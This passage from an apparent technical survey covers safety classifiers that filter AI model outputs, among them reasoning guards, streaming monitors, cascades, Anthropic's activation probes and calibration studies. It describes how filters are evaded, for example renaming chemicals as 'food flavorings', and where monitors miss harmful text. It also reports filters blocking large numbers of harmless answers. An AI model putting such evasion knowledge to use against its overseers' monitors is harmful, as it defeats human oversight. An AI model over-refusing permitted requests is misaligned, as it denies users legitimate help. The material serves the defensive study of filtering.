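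GLiGuard's headline speed advantage of 16 or 17 times comes from a comparison with the 8-billion-parameter version of Qwen3Guard on short texts or small batches. On texts of 1,024 tokens, GLiGuard was only 6.6 times as fast. Much of the delay in guard models comes from generating tokens rather than from model size. ShieldGemma is the largest guard in the table, but it was faster than Qwen3Guard because it generates only one token. The 4-billion-parameter Qwen3Guard handled about 2.3 texts a second at every batch size, while the 8-billion-parameter version rose from 2.5 to 19 as batches grew. Something in the test set-up was probably slowing the smaller model.

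GLiGuard still makes mistakes over single words, such as flagging the question "Like a gun?" as violence. It also missed harmful requests inside long stories. Some of its other apparent errors came from doubtful labels in the test sets. For example, annotators had marked a request for a hit man as safe.

GLiGuard reads its labels as input, but its developers claim only that users can combine the tasks and labels it was trained on, and they leave tests with other sets of labels to future work. Operators who write new rules every month will find better evidence for guards built to follow a written policy.

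### Guards that reason first

A reasoning guard writes an explanation before its verdict. Developers expect this to make the verdict more accurate, as it does in mathematics. But a reasoning guard may also differ from other guards in size, training data or base model, so a better score isn't enough to conclude that the reasoning helped.

Na's paper on LeanGuard, the 395-million-parameter filter mentioned at the start, separates these effects. In June 2026, Na trained the same small Llama model in two ways, using 127,465 examples that each had a verdict and a written chain of reasoning. One version learned to write the reasoning and then the verdict, and the other only the verdict. Their average F1 was 81.35 with reasoning and 81.42 without, a difference well within the variation between training runs.

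LeanGuard, an encoder trained on the same verdicts, averaged 82.90. GuardReasoner, the published reasoning guard that supplied the examples, scored 82.05 with about 1 billion parameters and 82.50 with 3 billion. LeanGuard's base model is newer, so Na claims only that a small encoder is sufficient. The comparison between the two Llama versions is better evidence about reasoning.

Na also argues that the reasoning guard has decided before it starts to explain. When it reasoned again about the same text, the majority verdict changed in only 5% of cases. This is weak evidence by itself, because repeating a long multiplication should also give the same answer, even though the working is necessary. In a more persuasive test, Na trained a simple classifier to read the verdict from the model's internal state at the end of the reasoning, then applied it to earlier states. The classifier's confidence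 that the text was harmful was about 0.67 both near the beginning and at the end.

These results don't prove that a guard needs to reason on current benchmarks. Reasoning could still help on harder cases, and Na expects it to help with policies that require several steps or a look-up.

### Scores of almost exactly zero or one

Reasoning can make the threshold useless. *When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?* (Na, July 2026) introduced ResponseGuard, a 2-billion-parameter model that judges an answer together with the request and any image, without generating any text.

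ResponseGuard condenses the exchange into one list of numbers and measures its similarity to two stored "safe" lists and four "harmful" ones, all learned in training. For the *K* lists in each group, with similarities *c*ₖ between −1 and 1,

*z* = ln [ (1/*K*) Σ exp(*c*ₖ / 0.2) ]

score = 1 / (1 + exp(*z*(safe) − *z*(harmful)))

If every harmful list has a similarity of 0.5 and every safe list has a similarity of 0.3, the two values of *z* are 2.5 and 1.5, and the score is 0.73. Small changes in similarity produce small changes in the score, so an operator can adjust the threshold gradually.

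Na compared it with GuardReasoner-VL, a reasoning guard with 3 billion parameters. Of GuardReasoner-VL's scores, 99.8% were at zero or one. When Na limited GuardReasoner-VL to flagging 1% of harmless texts, its recall fell to about a tenth of its previous value. If a guard gives 5% of harmless texts a score of exactly 1, flagging every text with that score exceeds a 1% limit, and any higher threshold flags nothing.

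The earlier text-only experiment with LeanGuard produced a similar result. At a false-alarm rate of 1%, LeanGuard caught 44.8% of the harmful texts and the reasoning guard caught 10.1%.

The extreme scores probably arise because the software reads the verdict's probability after the reasoning. Once the guard has written several sentences arguing that an answer is harmful, the word "harmful" is almost certain to follow. A score that took account of other possible explanations would be

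*P*(harmful | text) = Σᵣ *P*(*r* | text) × *P*(harmful | text, *r*)

where the sum runs over every chain of reasoning *r* the guard might write. An operator could approximate it by running the guard ten times and counting the verdicts. This would cost ten times as much and might not help, because Na found that new reasoning changed only 2.5% of GuardReasoner-VL's verdicts on text and 7.8% on images. Most texts would still score zero or ten out of ten.

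ResponseGuard had an average F1 of 77.31 on answers, slightly higher than the reasoning guard (76.56) and its more efficient version (77.14). It was also much faster, taking 68 milliseconds per verdict, while the reasoning guard took about 10 seconds and wrote about 238 tokens.

On requests, the reasoning guard scored 78.71 and the guard without reasoning scored 75.91. Most of this gap came from images, since the scores on text alone were 78.74 and 77.76. Na suspects that both guards have a weakness in processing images, but did not retrain that part of either model to test this. Both of Na's papers promote a guard without reasoning and use reasoning guards from only one family, so other designs may produce more useful scores.

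### The case for reasoning

The evidence for reasoning guards is strongest on unfamiliar and difficult policies. *AdaGuard* (Kazemi Rad, Dai and colleagues, 2026) describes a guard from the bank Capital One, which is a different system from the one in the September paper of the same name. The guard receives a list of policies with each request and gives a verdict on each policy. It can reason about all of the policies, none of them, or only those it predicts will be difficult.

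To teach the guard when to reason, Kazemi Rad and colleagues compared its verdict after reasoning with a separate verdict it gave without reasoning. The guard earned the largest reward, 1.5 points, when reasoning corrected a mistake, and lost 1.25 points when reasoning spoiled a correct verdict. When both verdicts were correct, reasoning earned slightly less on an easy case than on a hard one.

The table shows results for a version built on Gemma 4 E4B, a small Google model. The "new policies" come from categories that Kazemi Rad and colleagues kept out of training.

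| Mode | F1, public safety tests | F1, new policies | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| No reasoning | 89.8 | 86.6 | 2.64 s |
| Reasoning about every policy | 90.0 | 88.2 | 11.55 s |
| Guard chooses | 90.8 | 88.2 | 7.45 s |

On the public tests, constant reasoning gained only 0.2 points, which agrees with Na's result. On new policies, reasoning helped mainly on the hard cases and made little difference on the easy ones. It raised F1 on the hard cases by 7 to 9 points before the final stage of training, and after full training it raised F1 from 21.8 to 44.9 in a guard built on a small Nvidia model.

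Reasoning could help a guard apply a rule with an exception. Suppose the health service's policy allows adult doses, but allows them for medicines on a restricted list only if the answer quotes the official leaflet. To judge a draft, a guard has to identify the patient's age, check the list and look for the quotation. It may manage this in a single pass, but if it writes down each step, it can use the earlier results in the later ones.

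Reasoning also introduces mistakes. By the end of training, it corrected about 23% of the verdicts that the Gemma version reasoned about and turned about 17% from right to wrong. More reasoning can also lower scores. In the same tests, OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard-20b averaged 90.5 on its lowest reasoning setting and 82.0 on its highest, while the average time rose from 8 to 63 seconds.

*LPG* (2026) attributes some of the trouble to free-form reasoning, finding that guards that reason this way tend to skim the policy and rely on what they learned in training. Its own guard follows a fixed order, analysing the intent behind the text, picking out the relevant rules, checking each one, and then giving the verdict with the numbers of any broken rules. Shorter reasoning may also be enough. In *Safety Through Reasoning* (2025), an 8-billion-parameter guard judging requests under custom policies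 averaged 0.871 F1 with full reasoning and 0.854 with a single sentence of reasoning.

Kazemi Rad and colleagues' results are limited as evidence about output filters. The researchers tested requests rather than answers, and the same synthetic process produced the new policies and the training data. They also defined a hard case by how much three models disagreed about it, which may not match what a human moderator finds hard.

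Their other argument is that written reasons let a company audit its filter, which matters in regulated industries. Na accepts that the reasons are useful for this even if they never change a verdict. But if the guard reaches its verdict before writing the reasons, they may not be what produced it, so an auditor should check them against the text. Na suggests using a fast guard for every verdict and generating an explanation only on request. In the earlier example, explaining every flag would take 1,890 explanations, while reasoning about every draft would take 100,000.

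## Checking text while it is written and escalating doubtful cases

Most of the guards in the previous section check a finished answer. But chat services usually show an answer while the main model is still writing it, so the reader has seen nearly all of it before the guard can check it.

### Holding back, retracting and stopping midway

The simplest solution is to hold the answer back until the guard has passed it, but the reader then has to wait for the main model to finish. *Predict, Don't React* (Kavumba, Wataoka and colleagues, 2026) reports 99.2 milliseconds per token for the 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 3 and 9.8 milliseconds for the 8-billion-parameter version. At those speeds, the reader would wait about 50 seconds for a 500-token answer from the larger model and about five seconds for one from the smaller model, a delay many people would accept.

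Alternatively, the service can show the text straight away and retract it if the guard flags it. Readers don't have to wait, but they may copy the text before it is retracted. Retraction is therefore a poor defence against dangerous instructions, which remain useful once copied.

A service can also check the unfinished answer repeatedly and stop the main model partway. If the display stays one sentence behind the main model, the software can replace the name in the health service's patient draft before the reader sees it. The instructions draft is harder to check in time, because its purpose may not be clear for several sentences.

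### Why fragments are harder to judge

A guard trained on complete answers treats any text it receives as complete. If it checks the health service's history draft just after the quoted slur, it has to judge the text without the next sentence, which explains who used the word and when. A fragment can also look safer than the finished answer. *From Judgment to Interference* (Li, Sheng and colleagues, NeurIPS 2025) gives the example of an answer that condemns poaching and then continues, after "However", with a step-by-step guide for people who want to do it anyway.

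Repeated checking raises the chance of a false alarm. If a guard model checked harmless 300-token answers after every token, and each check had an independent 0.1% chance of a false alarm, it would stop 26% of them. The true figure would be lower because the text barely changes between checks, so consecutive verdicts tend to agree.

Li and colleagues measured the effect by training several models on complete answers, then running them on each answer as it grew, token by token. They also trained three sizes of Alibaba's Qwen2.5 for unfinished text. The table gives F1 macro-averaged over harmful and harmless answers.

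| Model | Trained and tested on complete answers | Same training, tested on unfinished text | Trained for unfinished text |
|---|---|---|---|
| ModernBERT, 0.4 billion | 96.44 | 93.21 | – |
| Qwen2.5, 0.5 billion | 95.74 | 88.77 | 95.64 |
| Qwen2.5, 1.5 billion | 98.19 | 87.79 | 97.91 |
| Qwen2.5, 7 billion | 92.75 | 78.60 | 97.45 |

On unfinished text, the largest guard model trained on complete answers caught 98% of the harmful answers but also stopped 37% of the harmless ones. For that model at least, false alarms seem to be a bigger problem than stopping harmful answers late, which is what Li and colleagues expect from such guards.

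That model also scored oddly low on complete answers, below a version one fourteenth its size, so its training may have gone wrong. The 1.5-billion-parameter model is probably a better guide. It lost about ten points on unfinished text, and the right training recovered almost all of them.

### Training on unfinished text with FineHarm

To train a guard for unfinished text, Li and colleagues needed to know which parts of an answer are harmful, so they built FineHarm, a collection of about 29,000 requests and answers with a label for every word. A language model labelled each sentence as harmful or harmless, and they discarded answers whose sentence labels contradicted the label of the whole answer. They then marked the nouns, verbs and adjectives in each harmful sentence as harmful, but not words such as prepositions.

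This rule is crude. If "Heat the water in a clean pan" belongs to a dangerous recipe, then "water", "clean" and "pan" all count as harmful words. Li and colleagues tried two other methods, including asking a strong language model to pick out the words, but found the results worse.

Their guard, the Streaming Content Monitor, has two parts during training. One scores every token, and the other scores the whole answer once it is complete. Training minimises

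loss = *α* × *L*(tokens) + (1 − *α*) × *L*(answer) + *β* × *L*(logic)

The first two terms penalise wrong scores for tokens and for whole answers, and *α* and *β* set the balance. The third term penalises the guard for calling an answer harmful without finding a harmful token in it. With *a* for the answer's score and *t* for the highest token score,

*L*(logic) = −ln [1 − *a*(1 − *t*)]

If the answer scores 0.9 and no token scores above 0.2, this penalty is 1.27. If one token scores 0.95 instead, the penalty drops to 0.05. The token scorer therefore learns something about how an unfinished answer will turn out. After training, Li and colleagues discard the scorer for whole answers.

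The service stops an answer once the monitor has flagged *k* tokens. As *k* rises from 1 to 10, precision increases from about 0.84 to 0.98, but the share of harmful answers caught falls from about 0.99 to 0.91. Li and colleagues suggest a small *k* for a children's service and a larger one for customer support, where interruptions annoy people.

On average, the monitor stopped a harmful answer after 18% of its tokens. In an answer of 500 tokens, the reader would have seen about 90.

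The early stops may be partly due to the make-up of FineHarm. About 99% of its harmful answers follow a harmful request, and only 160 follow a harmless one, as in the earlier pesticide example. The monitor also reads the request, so it often only has to recognise whether the main model has started to comply or refuse, which is usually clear from the first few words. All the scores also come from FineHarm's own test set, which was labelled by the same process as the training data.

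### Forecasting the rest of an answer

Other guards for unfinished text, such as Alibaba's Qwen3Guard-Stream, learn to find the point at which an answer becomes unsafe. StreamGuard, which Kavumba and colleagues introduced in April 2026, instead estimates how harmful the finished answer is likely to be. In their example, the fragment "To build a bomb, first you must" contains no usable instruction yet, but most continuations would.

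For a request *x* and the answer so far *y*, the guard tries to predict

*V*(*x*, *y*) = E[ *O*(*x*, *y* + rest) ]

where *O* is a judge's score between 0 and 1 for the finished answer, and E is the average over plausible continuations. To estimate this average for the training data, Kavumba and colleagues had four open models write four continuations each, and the full-text version of Qwen3Guard scored all 16 finished answers. If 12 of them scored 1 and four scored 0, the fragment's target would be 0.75. StreamGuard learns to predict the target from the fragment alone, so it writes no continuations in use.

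Averaging over continuations keeps the word "The" from counting as unsafe, because most answers that begin with it are harmless. Giving every fragment the label of the finished answer takes less computation, but "The" would then count as unsafe whenever it began an unsafe answer.

Kavumba and colleagues tested the timing of stops on 813 unsafe answers, each marked at the sentence where it becomes unsafe. They counted a stop as on time if it came by the end of that sentence.

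| Guard | On time | Late | Missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| StreamGuard, 8 billion | 92.6% | 2.5% | 4.9% |
| StreamGuard, 1 billion (Llama) | 92.9% | 1.6% | 5.5% |
| Qwen3Guard-Stream, 8 billion, strict | 89.9% | 2.2% | 7.9% |

StreamGuard modestly outperforms Qwen3Guard-Stream. Both 8-billion-parameter guards wrongly flagged about 4.5% of harmless answers that resemble unsafe ones, so StreamGuard's lead did not come from flagging more text indiscriminately. In 91% of the test answers, the marked sentence is the first one, which leaves little to forecast. The test is therefore weak evidence of how the guards handle answers that begin harmlessly and turn dangerous later.

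The training target also affects how readily the guard stops an answer. When Kavumba and colleagues based the target on the worst of the 16 continuations instead of the average, on-time stops rose to 95.1%, but false alarms on the harmless answers rose from 4.5% to 6.8%.

Checking unfinished text still works slightly less well than checking complete answers. Over six tests of answers, StreamGuard averaged an F1 of 81.9, compared with 83.6 for the version of Qwen3Guard that reads complete answers. That version also supplied the scores used to train StreamGuard, so StreamGuard probably inherited some of its mistakes.

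A guard that works alongside the main model also has to keep up with it. On H100 chips, the different sizes of StreamGuard took between 2.4 and 9.5 milliseconds per decision. With *r* for the guard's time per decision and *g* for the main model's time per token, the number of extra tokens that reach the reader after the guard has enough text to object is about

max(0, ⌈*r*/*g*⌉ − 1)

where ⌈ ⌉ means rounding up. The slowest StreamGuard takes 9.5 milliseconds and the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 takes 9.8 per token, so the ratio is 0.97 and no extra tokens get through. A guard that took 25 milliseconds would let through two. With the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3, every StreamGuard has time to spare. These are averages, however, and a busy server may not keep such a steady pace. The formula also ignores the tokens that led to the decision, which are already on the screen unless the service holds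 some text back.

### What a cascade costs

A guard of 8 billion parameters that reads every token of an answer needs roughly as much computation as a main model of the same size needs to write it. A cascade reduces this cost. A cheap first stage checks everything, and only the doubtful cases go to a more accurate second stage. With *c*₁ and *c*₂ for the cost of each check and *e* for the share of texts that the first stage escalates,

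average cost = *c*₁ + *e* × *c*₂

If a first-stage check uses 1 unit of compute, a second-stage check uses 3, and the first stage escalates 10% of drafts, then checking 100,000 drafts uses 100,000 + 10,000 × 3 = 130,000 units, or 1.3 per draft. Running only the second-stage check on every draft would use 300,000 units.

In this example, the first stage accounts for 77% of the cost, so halving its cost would save 50,000 units, while halving the share of escalated drafts would save 15,000. A cascade costs less than sending every draft straight to the second stage only if *e*, the share escalated, is less than 1 − *c*₁/*c*₂, which is two thirds here.

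The second stage can correct the first stage's false alarms but not its misses, because it never receives the texts that the first stage passes. If the first stage escalates 98% of prohibited drafts and the second flags 90% of those, the cascade catches 88.2%. Operators can therefore give the first stage a low threshold for escalation, since a false alarm there adds only one check and the reader never notices it.

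### Learning which cases to escalate

*SafeRoute* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2025) points out a flaw in escalating a text whenever the small guard is uncertain. That uncertainty indicates that the small guard may be wrong, but not whether the larger guard would be right. If both would make the same mistake, the second check does not help.

One study used the 1-billion-parameter version of Llama Guard 3 as a small guard and the 8-billion-parameter version as a large one. One of its examples is a question about the quickest way to dispose of a body in the video game *Hitman*. The small guard flagged the answer and the large one correctly passed it, so this case is worth escalating.

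On one public test set, the small guard had an F1 of 0.670 and the large one 0.705. A perfect router, which used the large guard only where the small one was wrong and the large one right, would have scored 0.810 while escalating 5.09% of the texts. It would beat the large guard because the small one is sometimes right where the large one is wrong. Nobody can build this router because it requires the correct labels in advance, but its score is an upper limit for routing between these two guards on this test set.

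SafeRoute is a small network trained to approximate it. Its input is the list of numbers from which the small guard derives its verdict, so it adds little computation. Lee and colleagues labelled each training text 1 if only the large guard judged it correctly and 0 otherwise. Few texts were labelled 1, so they used a language model to write seven paraphrases of each training example to provide more.

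They compared SafeRoute with escalation by entropy, a measure of the small guard's uncertainty. If *q* is the probability of harm according to the small guard,

*H* = −*q* log₂ *q* − (1 − *q*) log₂ (1 − *q*)

The entropy rule escalates a text if *H* is above 0.5, that is, if *q* is between about 0.11 and 0.89. The scores below are F1 for choosing the right texts to escalate.

| Test set | Entropy | SafeRoute |
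|---|---|---|
| WildGuardMix (answers) | 0.295 | 0.543 |
| XSTest (answers) | 0.247 | 0.499 |
| HarmBench (answers) | 0.409 | 0.512 |
| OpenAI Moderation (requests) | 0.417 | 0.350 |
| Average of all six sets | 0.347 | 0.496 |

SafeRoute was clearly better on answers, which matter most for an output filter, but its F1 of about 0.5 still means many wrong choices. With SafeRoute, the combined guards were about as accurate as the large guard alone and much less accurate than with the perfect router. Recalibrating the small guard's confidence made the entropy rule worse, and the usual recalibration method lowered the rule's average score to 0.166.

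Lee and colleagues also derive a limit on the harm that wrong choices can do. If *R* is the average loss of the guards with SafeRoute and *R*\* is the loss with perfect routing,

*R* ≤ *R*\* + *M* √*P*(wrong choice)

*M* is the root mean square of the difference between the two guards' losses, so a wrong choice matters less if the guards mostly agree. If SafeRoute chose wrongly for 4% of texts, the limit would be *R*\* + 0.2*M*. The limit is mainly useful for showing what to improve.

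Lee and colleagues also gave the router the large guard's internal activations, which improved accuracy. But getting those activations meant running the large guard on every text, so the system became slower than using the large guard alone.

### Constitutional Classifiers++

In January 2026, Anthropic described *Constitutional Classifiers++*, a complete system that combines streaming checks with a cascade. It succeeds the filters from 2025, which judged requests and answers separately. Its policy covers chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

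When separate filters check the request and the answer, a user can get around them by telling the main model to call chemicals "food flavorings", so that the answer on its own looks something like a recipe. Anthropic therefore replaced the two filters with one that reads the request and then checks the answer in batches of tokens, with the whole conversation as context. The new filter, a version of the small Anthropic model Claude Haiku 3.5, cost 50% more to run than the two older filters, partly because it is larger than the old answer filter.

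Anthropic then tried a cascade of two language models. As in the example above, the first stage costs about a third as much as the second and escalates about 10% of the traffic. This cut the cost by a factor of 5.4, but a threefold reduction came from using a newer, more efficient model in the second stage.

The cascade formula shows that the first stage accounted for most of the remaining computation, so that was the next place to reduce it. In the final system, the first stage is a linear probe. The main model computes a list of numbers, called activations, at each layer for each token it writes. The probe multiplies each activation by a learned weight and adds the results to get a raw score *z*. The same formula as in GLiGuard then turns *z* into a probability of harm.

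The probe uses activations that the main model already computes, so it adds almost no computation. For Google's 27-billion-parameter Gemma 3, Anthropic's researchers estimate that a probe needs about 377,000 operations per token. A separate guard model with 4 billion parameters would need about 8 billion, some 21,000 times as many.

The probe has to judge unfinished text, and its training data has only one label for each whole exchange. Suppose that two answers share a harmless opening and only one of them turns harmful. Ordinary training would push the probe's score for the opening towards 0.5, although nothing in it is harmful. FineHarm solves this problem with word labels and StreamGuard with sampled continuations. Anthropic gives each token position *t* a weight in the training loss,

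*w*ₜ = exp(*z*ₜ) / Σₛ exp(*z*ₛ)

where the sum runs over all positions *s* in the exchange. If three positions have raw scores of −2, −1 and 3, their weights are 0.7%, 1.8% and 97.6%. In a harmful exchange, the probe can therefore give the harmless opening a low score with almost no penalty. In a harmless exchange, the same weights punish any confident alarm severely, which suits a system where one flag ends the answer. The scores are also averages over 16 tokens, so one odd token cannot trigger an alarm.

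When the probe's score passes a threshold, the exchange goes to the second stage, a filter based on Claude Haiku 4.5. The system then combines the raw scores of both:

*z*(final) = 0.55 × *z*(probe) + 0.45 × *z*(filter)

Suppose that a toxicology student's question gets 2.0 from the probe and −3.0 from the filter. The final score is −0.25, which corresponds to a probability of 44%, so with a threshold of 50% the answer would continue. Such cases matter because the probe flagged more harmless scientific requests than the separate filters did. Combining the probe with a language-model filter also helps because they tend to make different mistakes. Their scores were less correlated than those of two language-model filters.

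Anthropic tested the final system in the background on real traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5 during December 2025. The table compares it with the earlier versions and gives costs relative to those of the separate request and answer filters.

| System | Relative cost | Share of real traffic refused |
|---|---|---|
| Separate request and answer filters | 100% | 0.073% |
| One filter for the whole exchange | 150% | 0.038% |
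| Cascade of two language models | 27.8% | 0.036% |
| Probe, then language model | 3.5% | 0.050% |

The probe escalated about 5.5% of the traffic. If the probe uses almost no compute and a second-stage check still uses 3 units, the average is 0.055 × 3 = 0.165 units per exchange, about an eighth of the 1.3 units in the earlier example. Anthropic reports the same eightfold reduction. The headline figure of about 40-fold compares the final system with the single filter for the whole exchange, which uses the most compute of any version in the table. The reduction is about 29-fold compared with the earlier separate filters.

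Two of the earlier versions had even lower refusal rates than the final system's 0.05%. The separate filters refused only 0.073% in this comparison, so the cascade doesn't explain the whole drop from the 0.38% that Anthropic reported in 2025. The final system's advantages are that it uses less computation and resists attack. Testers found no single method that got it to answer all eight target questions in as much detail as an unprotected model would.

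Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*, a shorter account for general readers, describes the 0.05% figure as the rate of refusals on harmless queries. The research paper defines it as the share of all queries that the system refused, so some of those refusals may have been correct. Out of 100,000 queries, about 5,500 would go to the second stage and 50 would be refused, but the false-alarm rate is unknown.

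The probe consists of learned weights applied to the main model's activations, so it benefits from the stronger model's processing of the text. Only the second stage is a separate, weaker model that evaluates the text independently. Operators who rent their main model cannot use the probe, just as they cannot use PGuard, and a developer has to train a new probe for each main model.

### OpenAI's biology monitoring

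OpenAI's biology monitoring, as the company described it in 2025, also has two stages, but the first sorts texts by topic. According to *Constitutional Classifiers++*, a fast classifier decides whether a text concerns biology, and only biology texts go on to a second check that uses more compute. Anthropic's probe looks for signs of misuse instead. A pupil's question about how yeast makes bread rise would reach OpenAI's second stage but probably not Anthropic's.

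OpenAI has since added checks that resemble Anthropic's probe. The *GPT-5.6 System Card* (July 2026) describes new "activation classifiers" for sensitive subjects on Sol, the family's flagship model, and on the cheaper Terra, which can stop an unsafe answer while the model is writing it. OpenAI also scans certain conversations and blocks unsafe outputs in real time, and other systems look for patterns across several conversations. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026) also lists classifiers among the safeguards that supplement the model's own training.

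Recognising a topic is easier than recognising misuse, so a topic classifier can be small and still miss little. How much compute the cascade uses depends on the traffic. On a general chat service, few texts concern biology, so the second stage rarely runs. A health service would send nearly every draft to the second stage, and the cascade would use more compute than the second stage alone.

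## How often the filter is wrong

The cascades in the previous section escalate a text based on a filter's score, so they work well only if the filter is usually less confident when it is wrong. An operator also needs to know whether the filter mainly raises false alarms or mainly misses prohibited text, and whether a stated confidence of 90% means it is right nine times out of ten. A filter can do well on one of these and badly on the others, and a single accuracy figure doesn't measure them separately.

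Hu's Safety-Flag, the source of the two ToxiGen sentences quoted earlier, measures all three on the same texts. It uses about 200 items from each of seven public safety benchmarks, including requests to chatbots, statements about groups of people, and descriptions of moral and immoral actions. About half of the items are harmful, because a filter that flags everything would get a perfect score on a test with only harmful texts.

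Six general-purpose open models chose between (A), flag, and (B), do not flag, and rated their confidence from 1 to 10. Hu also recorded the probability each model assigned to the letter it chose. Four guard models judged the same items in their own formats, except for the benchmark on moral actions, which guards are not built to check.

### False alarms and misses

| Model | Type | False-alarm rate | Miss rate |
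|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | general | 84.8% | 7.7% |
| Mistral 7B | general | 40.3% | 10.2% |
| Gemma 2 9B | general | 27.2% | 7.5% |
| Qwen2.5 32B | general | 18.6% | 8.7% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | general | 15.1% | 26.1% |
| OLMo 2 7B | general | 9.8% | 54.1% |
| Aegis 7B | guard | 18.7% | 16.7% |
| WildGuard 7B | guard | 13.1% | 10.9% |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | guard | 4.8% | 34.5% |
| ShieldGemma 9B | guard | 3.8% | 50.2% |

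Llama 3.1 misses little because it flags almost everything, while OLMo 2 tends to pass texts, so it raises few false alarms but misses more than half of the harmful texts. Every guard raises fewer false alarms than the general models do on average, but Llama Guard 3 and ShieldGemma also miss many harmful texts. ShieldGemma's policy covers only four kinds of harm, so some of its misses are texts it was not meant to flag. Among the guards, WildGuard and Aegis have the best balance between misses and false alarms, but both were trained on data that overlaps with one of the benchmarks, which probably inflates their scores.

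Hu also ran two small OpenAI models for reference. GPT-4.1 mini missed 24.9% of the harmful items and had a false-alarm rate of 5.7%, while the newer GPT-5.4 mini missed 19.4% and had a false-alarm rate of 9.7%. A version of Llama 3.1 8B with extra training in reasoning missed 20.8% and had a false-alarm rate of 16.5%, so a model's size and basic design don't determine whether it tends to flag everything.

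The error rate also depends on the prompt. When Hu swapped the letters for "flag" and "do not flag", Llama's false-alarm rate on XSTest, which tests for overreaction, fell from 97% to 33%. On the moral-actions benchmark, the same swap cut the share of immoral actions OLMo missed from 80% to 2%, but OLMo then flagged 73% of the acceptable ones. The 85% and 54% in the table therefore apply to a model with one particular prompt. Hu did not try the swap on the guards.

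Only one of the seven benchmarks, BeaverTails, consistently pairs a request with an answer, as an output filter would see them. The six general models missed an average of 35% of the harmful items there, compared with 19% over all seven benchmarks, and OLMo missed 94%. This suggests that the overall miss rates understate how often the models would miss harmful answers, although one benchmark of 200 items isn't enough to confirm it.

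The study has other limits. The open models mostly date from 2023 and 2024, and all the items are in English and have no surrounding conversation. The sample is also small, so Llama Guard 3's 4.8%, which comes from about 600 harmless items, has a margin of error of nearly two percentage points. The labels seem mostly sound. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 relabelled 150 items and agreed with the original labels at kappas of 0.89 and 0.87, but at only 0.68 and 0.61 on the Aegis benchmark.

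### Confidence and temperature scaling

The usual measure of calibration is the expected calibration error, or ECE. An evaluator sorts the verdicts into groups by confidence and compares each group's average confidence with the share of its verdicts that were right. With *n*_b for the number of verdicts in group *b* and *N* for the total,

ECE = Σ_b (*n*_b / *N*) × |accuracy_b − confidence_b|

Suppose a filter gives 60 verdicts with a confidence of 0.95, of which 80% are right, and 40 with a confidence of 0.65, of which 60% are right. The expected calibration error (ECE) is 0.6 × 0.15 + 0.4 × 0.05, or 0.11.

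All six general models were overconfident, with an ECE between 0.126 for the larger Qwen2.5 and 0.368 for Llama. OLMo missed more than half of the harmful items but had one of the lowest ECEs, 0.127, because it was less confident in its verdicts. Llama's overall figure combines an ECE of 0.030 on harmful items with 0.730 on harmless ones, so its confidence was much less reliable on the texts where false alarms occur. The guards did better overall, with an ECE between 0.076 and 0.178.

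Temperature scaling is a simple correction for overconfidence. The filter's raw score is the logarithm of the odds it gives to "flag",

*z* = ln [ *P*(flag) / *P*(do not flag) ]

The operator divides this score by a constant *T*, the temperature, and turns the result back into a probability:

*P*(flag, corrected) = 1 / (1 + *e*^(−*z*/*T*))

A temperature above 1 moves every probability towards 50%. The operator chooses the *T* that makes the corrected probabilities best fit a labelled sample. Hu fitted *T* on half of the items and tested it on the other half. The best values ranged from 2.7 for OLMo to 9.0 for Llama. With OLMo's temperature, a probability of 99% becomes 85%, and with Llama's it becomes 62%. The correction reduced the ECE by a factor of 2.8 to 6, but Llama's was still 0.118.

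Temperature scaling makes a filter's scores reflect its error rate more accurately, but with a threshold of 0.5 it doesn't change the number of mistakes. Dividing *z* by a positive number never changes its sign, so every verdict stays the same. The division also preserves the order of the texts by score.

The corrected probabilities still need the adjustment for prevalence described earlier, because half of the sample was harmful. If one text in a thousand is harmful in the operator's traffic, the operator adds ln(1/999), or about −6.9, to the corrected score. The text that went from 99% to 85% then drops to about 0.5%.

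### Sending the doubtful half to people

If a filter is less confident when it is wrong, people can review its least confident verdicts. Hu ranked each model's verdicts by confidence, removed the least confident ones, and measured the error rate on the rest. The last column, calculated from these rates, gives the share of all mistakes that reviewing the least confident half would catch. Reviewing a random half would catch 50% of them on average.

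| Model | Errors with no review | Errors left after reviewing 20% | Errors left after reviewing 50% | Share of mistakes in the reviewed half |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 32B | 13.6% | 7.3% | 4.4% | 84% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 17.3% | 12.6% | 8.4% | 76% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 20.5% | 13.7% | 8.4% | 80% |
| Mistral 7B | 25.5% | 20.9% | 12.0% | 76% |
| OLMo 2 7B | 32.2% | 29.0% | 24.7% | 62% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 46.4% | 43.3% | 33.2% | 64% |

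(The error rates are shares of the verdicts that the model still makes alone.)

OLMo's low expected calibration error (ECE) helped little here. OLMo is wrong on about a quarter of even its most confident verdicts, whereas Gemma, which has a higher ECE, gains much more from review. Temperature scaling would not change any number in the table, because it keeps the texts in the same order of confidence.

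For all six models, the probability of the chosen letter ranked mistakes better than the confidence the model stated in words. The stated confidence was better calibrated. An operator could therefore reasonably use the probability to decide what to review and the stated confidence to report how likely the filter is to be right. Asking the model five times and counting how often its answers agreed gave the worst ranking for five of the six models, and ranked mistakes about as well as stated confidence for OLMo.

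A large service cannot review half of its traffic. At 30 seconds each, half a million answers would take more than 4,000 hours to read. The rates also count every case that reaches a reviewer as decided correctly, but reviewers make mistakes too. Those who labelled comments for Zhang and colleagues agreed only 70% of the time.

### A million answers

The first table gives separate rates for harmful and harmless texts, so it doesn't show how many flags are correct. Suppose the health service sends out a million answers, 1,000 of them prohibited, and each guard makes mistakes at the rates Hu measured.

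| Guard | Caught | Missed | False alarms | Flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 | 655 | 345 | 47,952 | 1.3% |
| ShieldGemma | 498 | 502 | 37,962 | 1.3% |
| WildGuard | 891 | 109 | 130,869 | 0.7% |
| Aegis | 833 | 167 | 186,813 | 0.4% |

Llama Guard 3 would block about 73 harmless answers for every prohibited one. For half of its flags to be correct, its false-alarm rate would have to be 73 times lower, at about 0.07%. WildGuard looked better balanced on the benchmark, where half of the items were harmful. In this scenario, it would catch 236 more prohibited answers than Llama Guard 3 but block almost 83,000 more harmless ones.

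Hu compares filters by their average cost per text,

*R* = (1 − *p*) × *f* + *p* × *λ* × *m*

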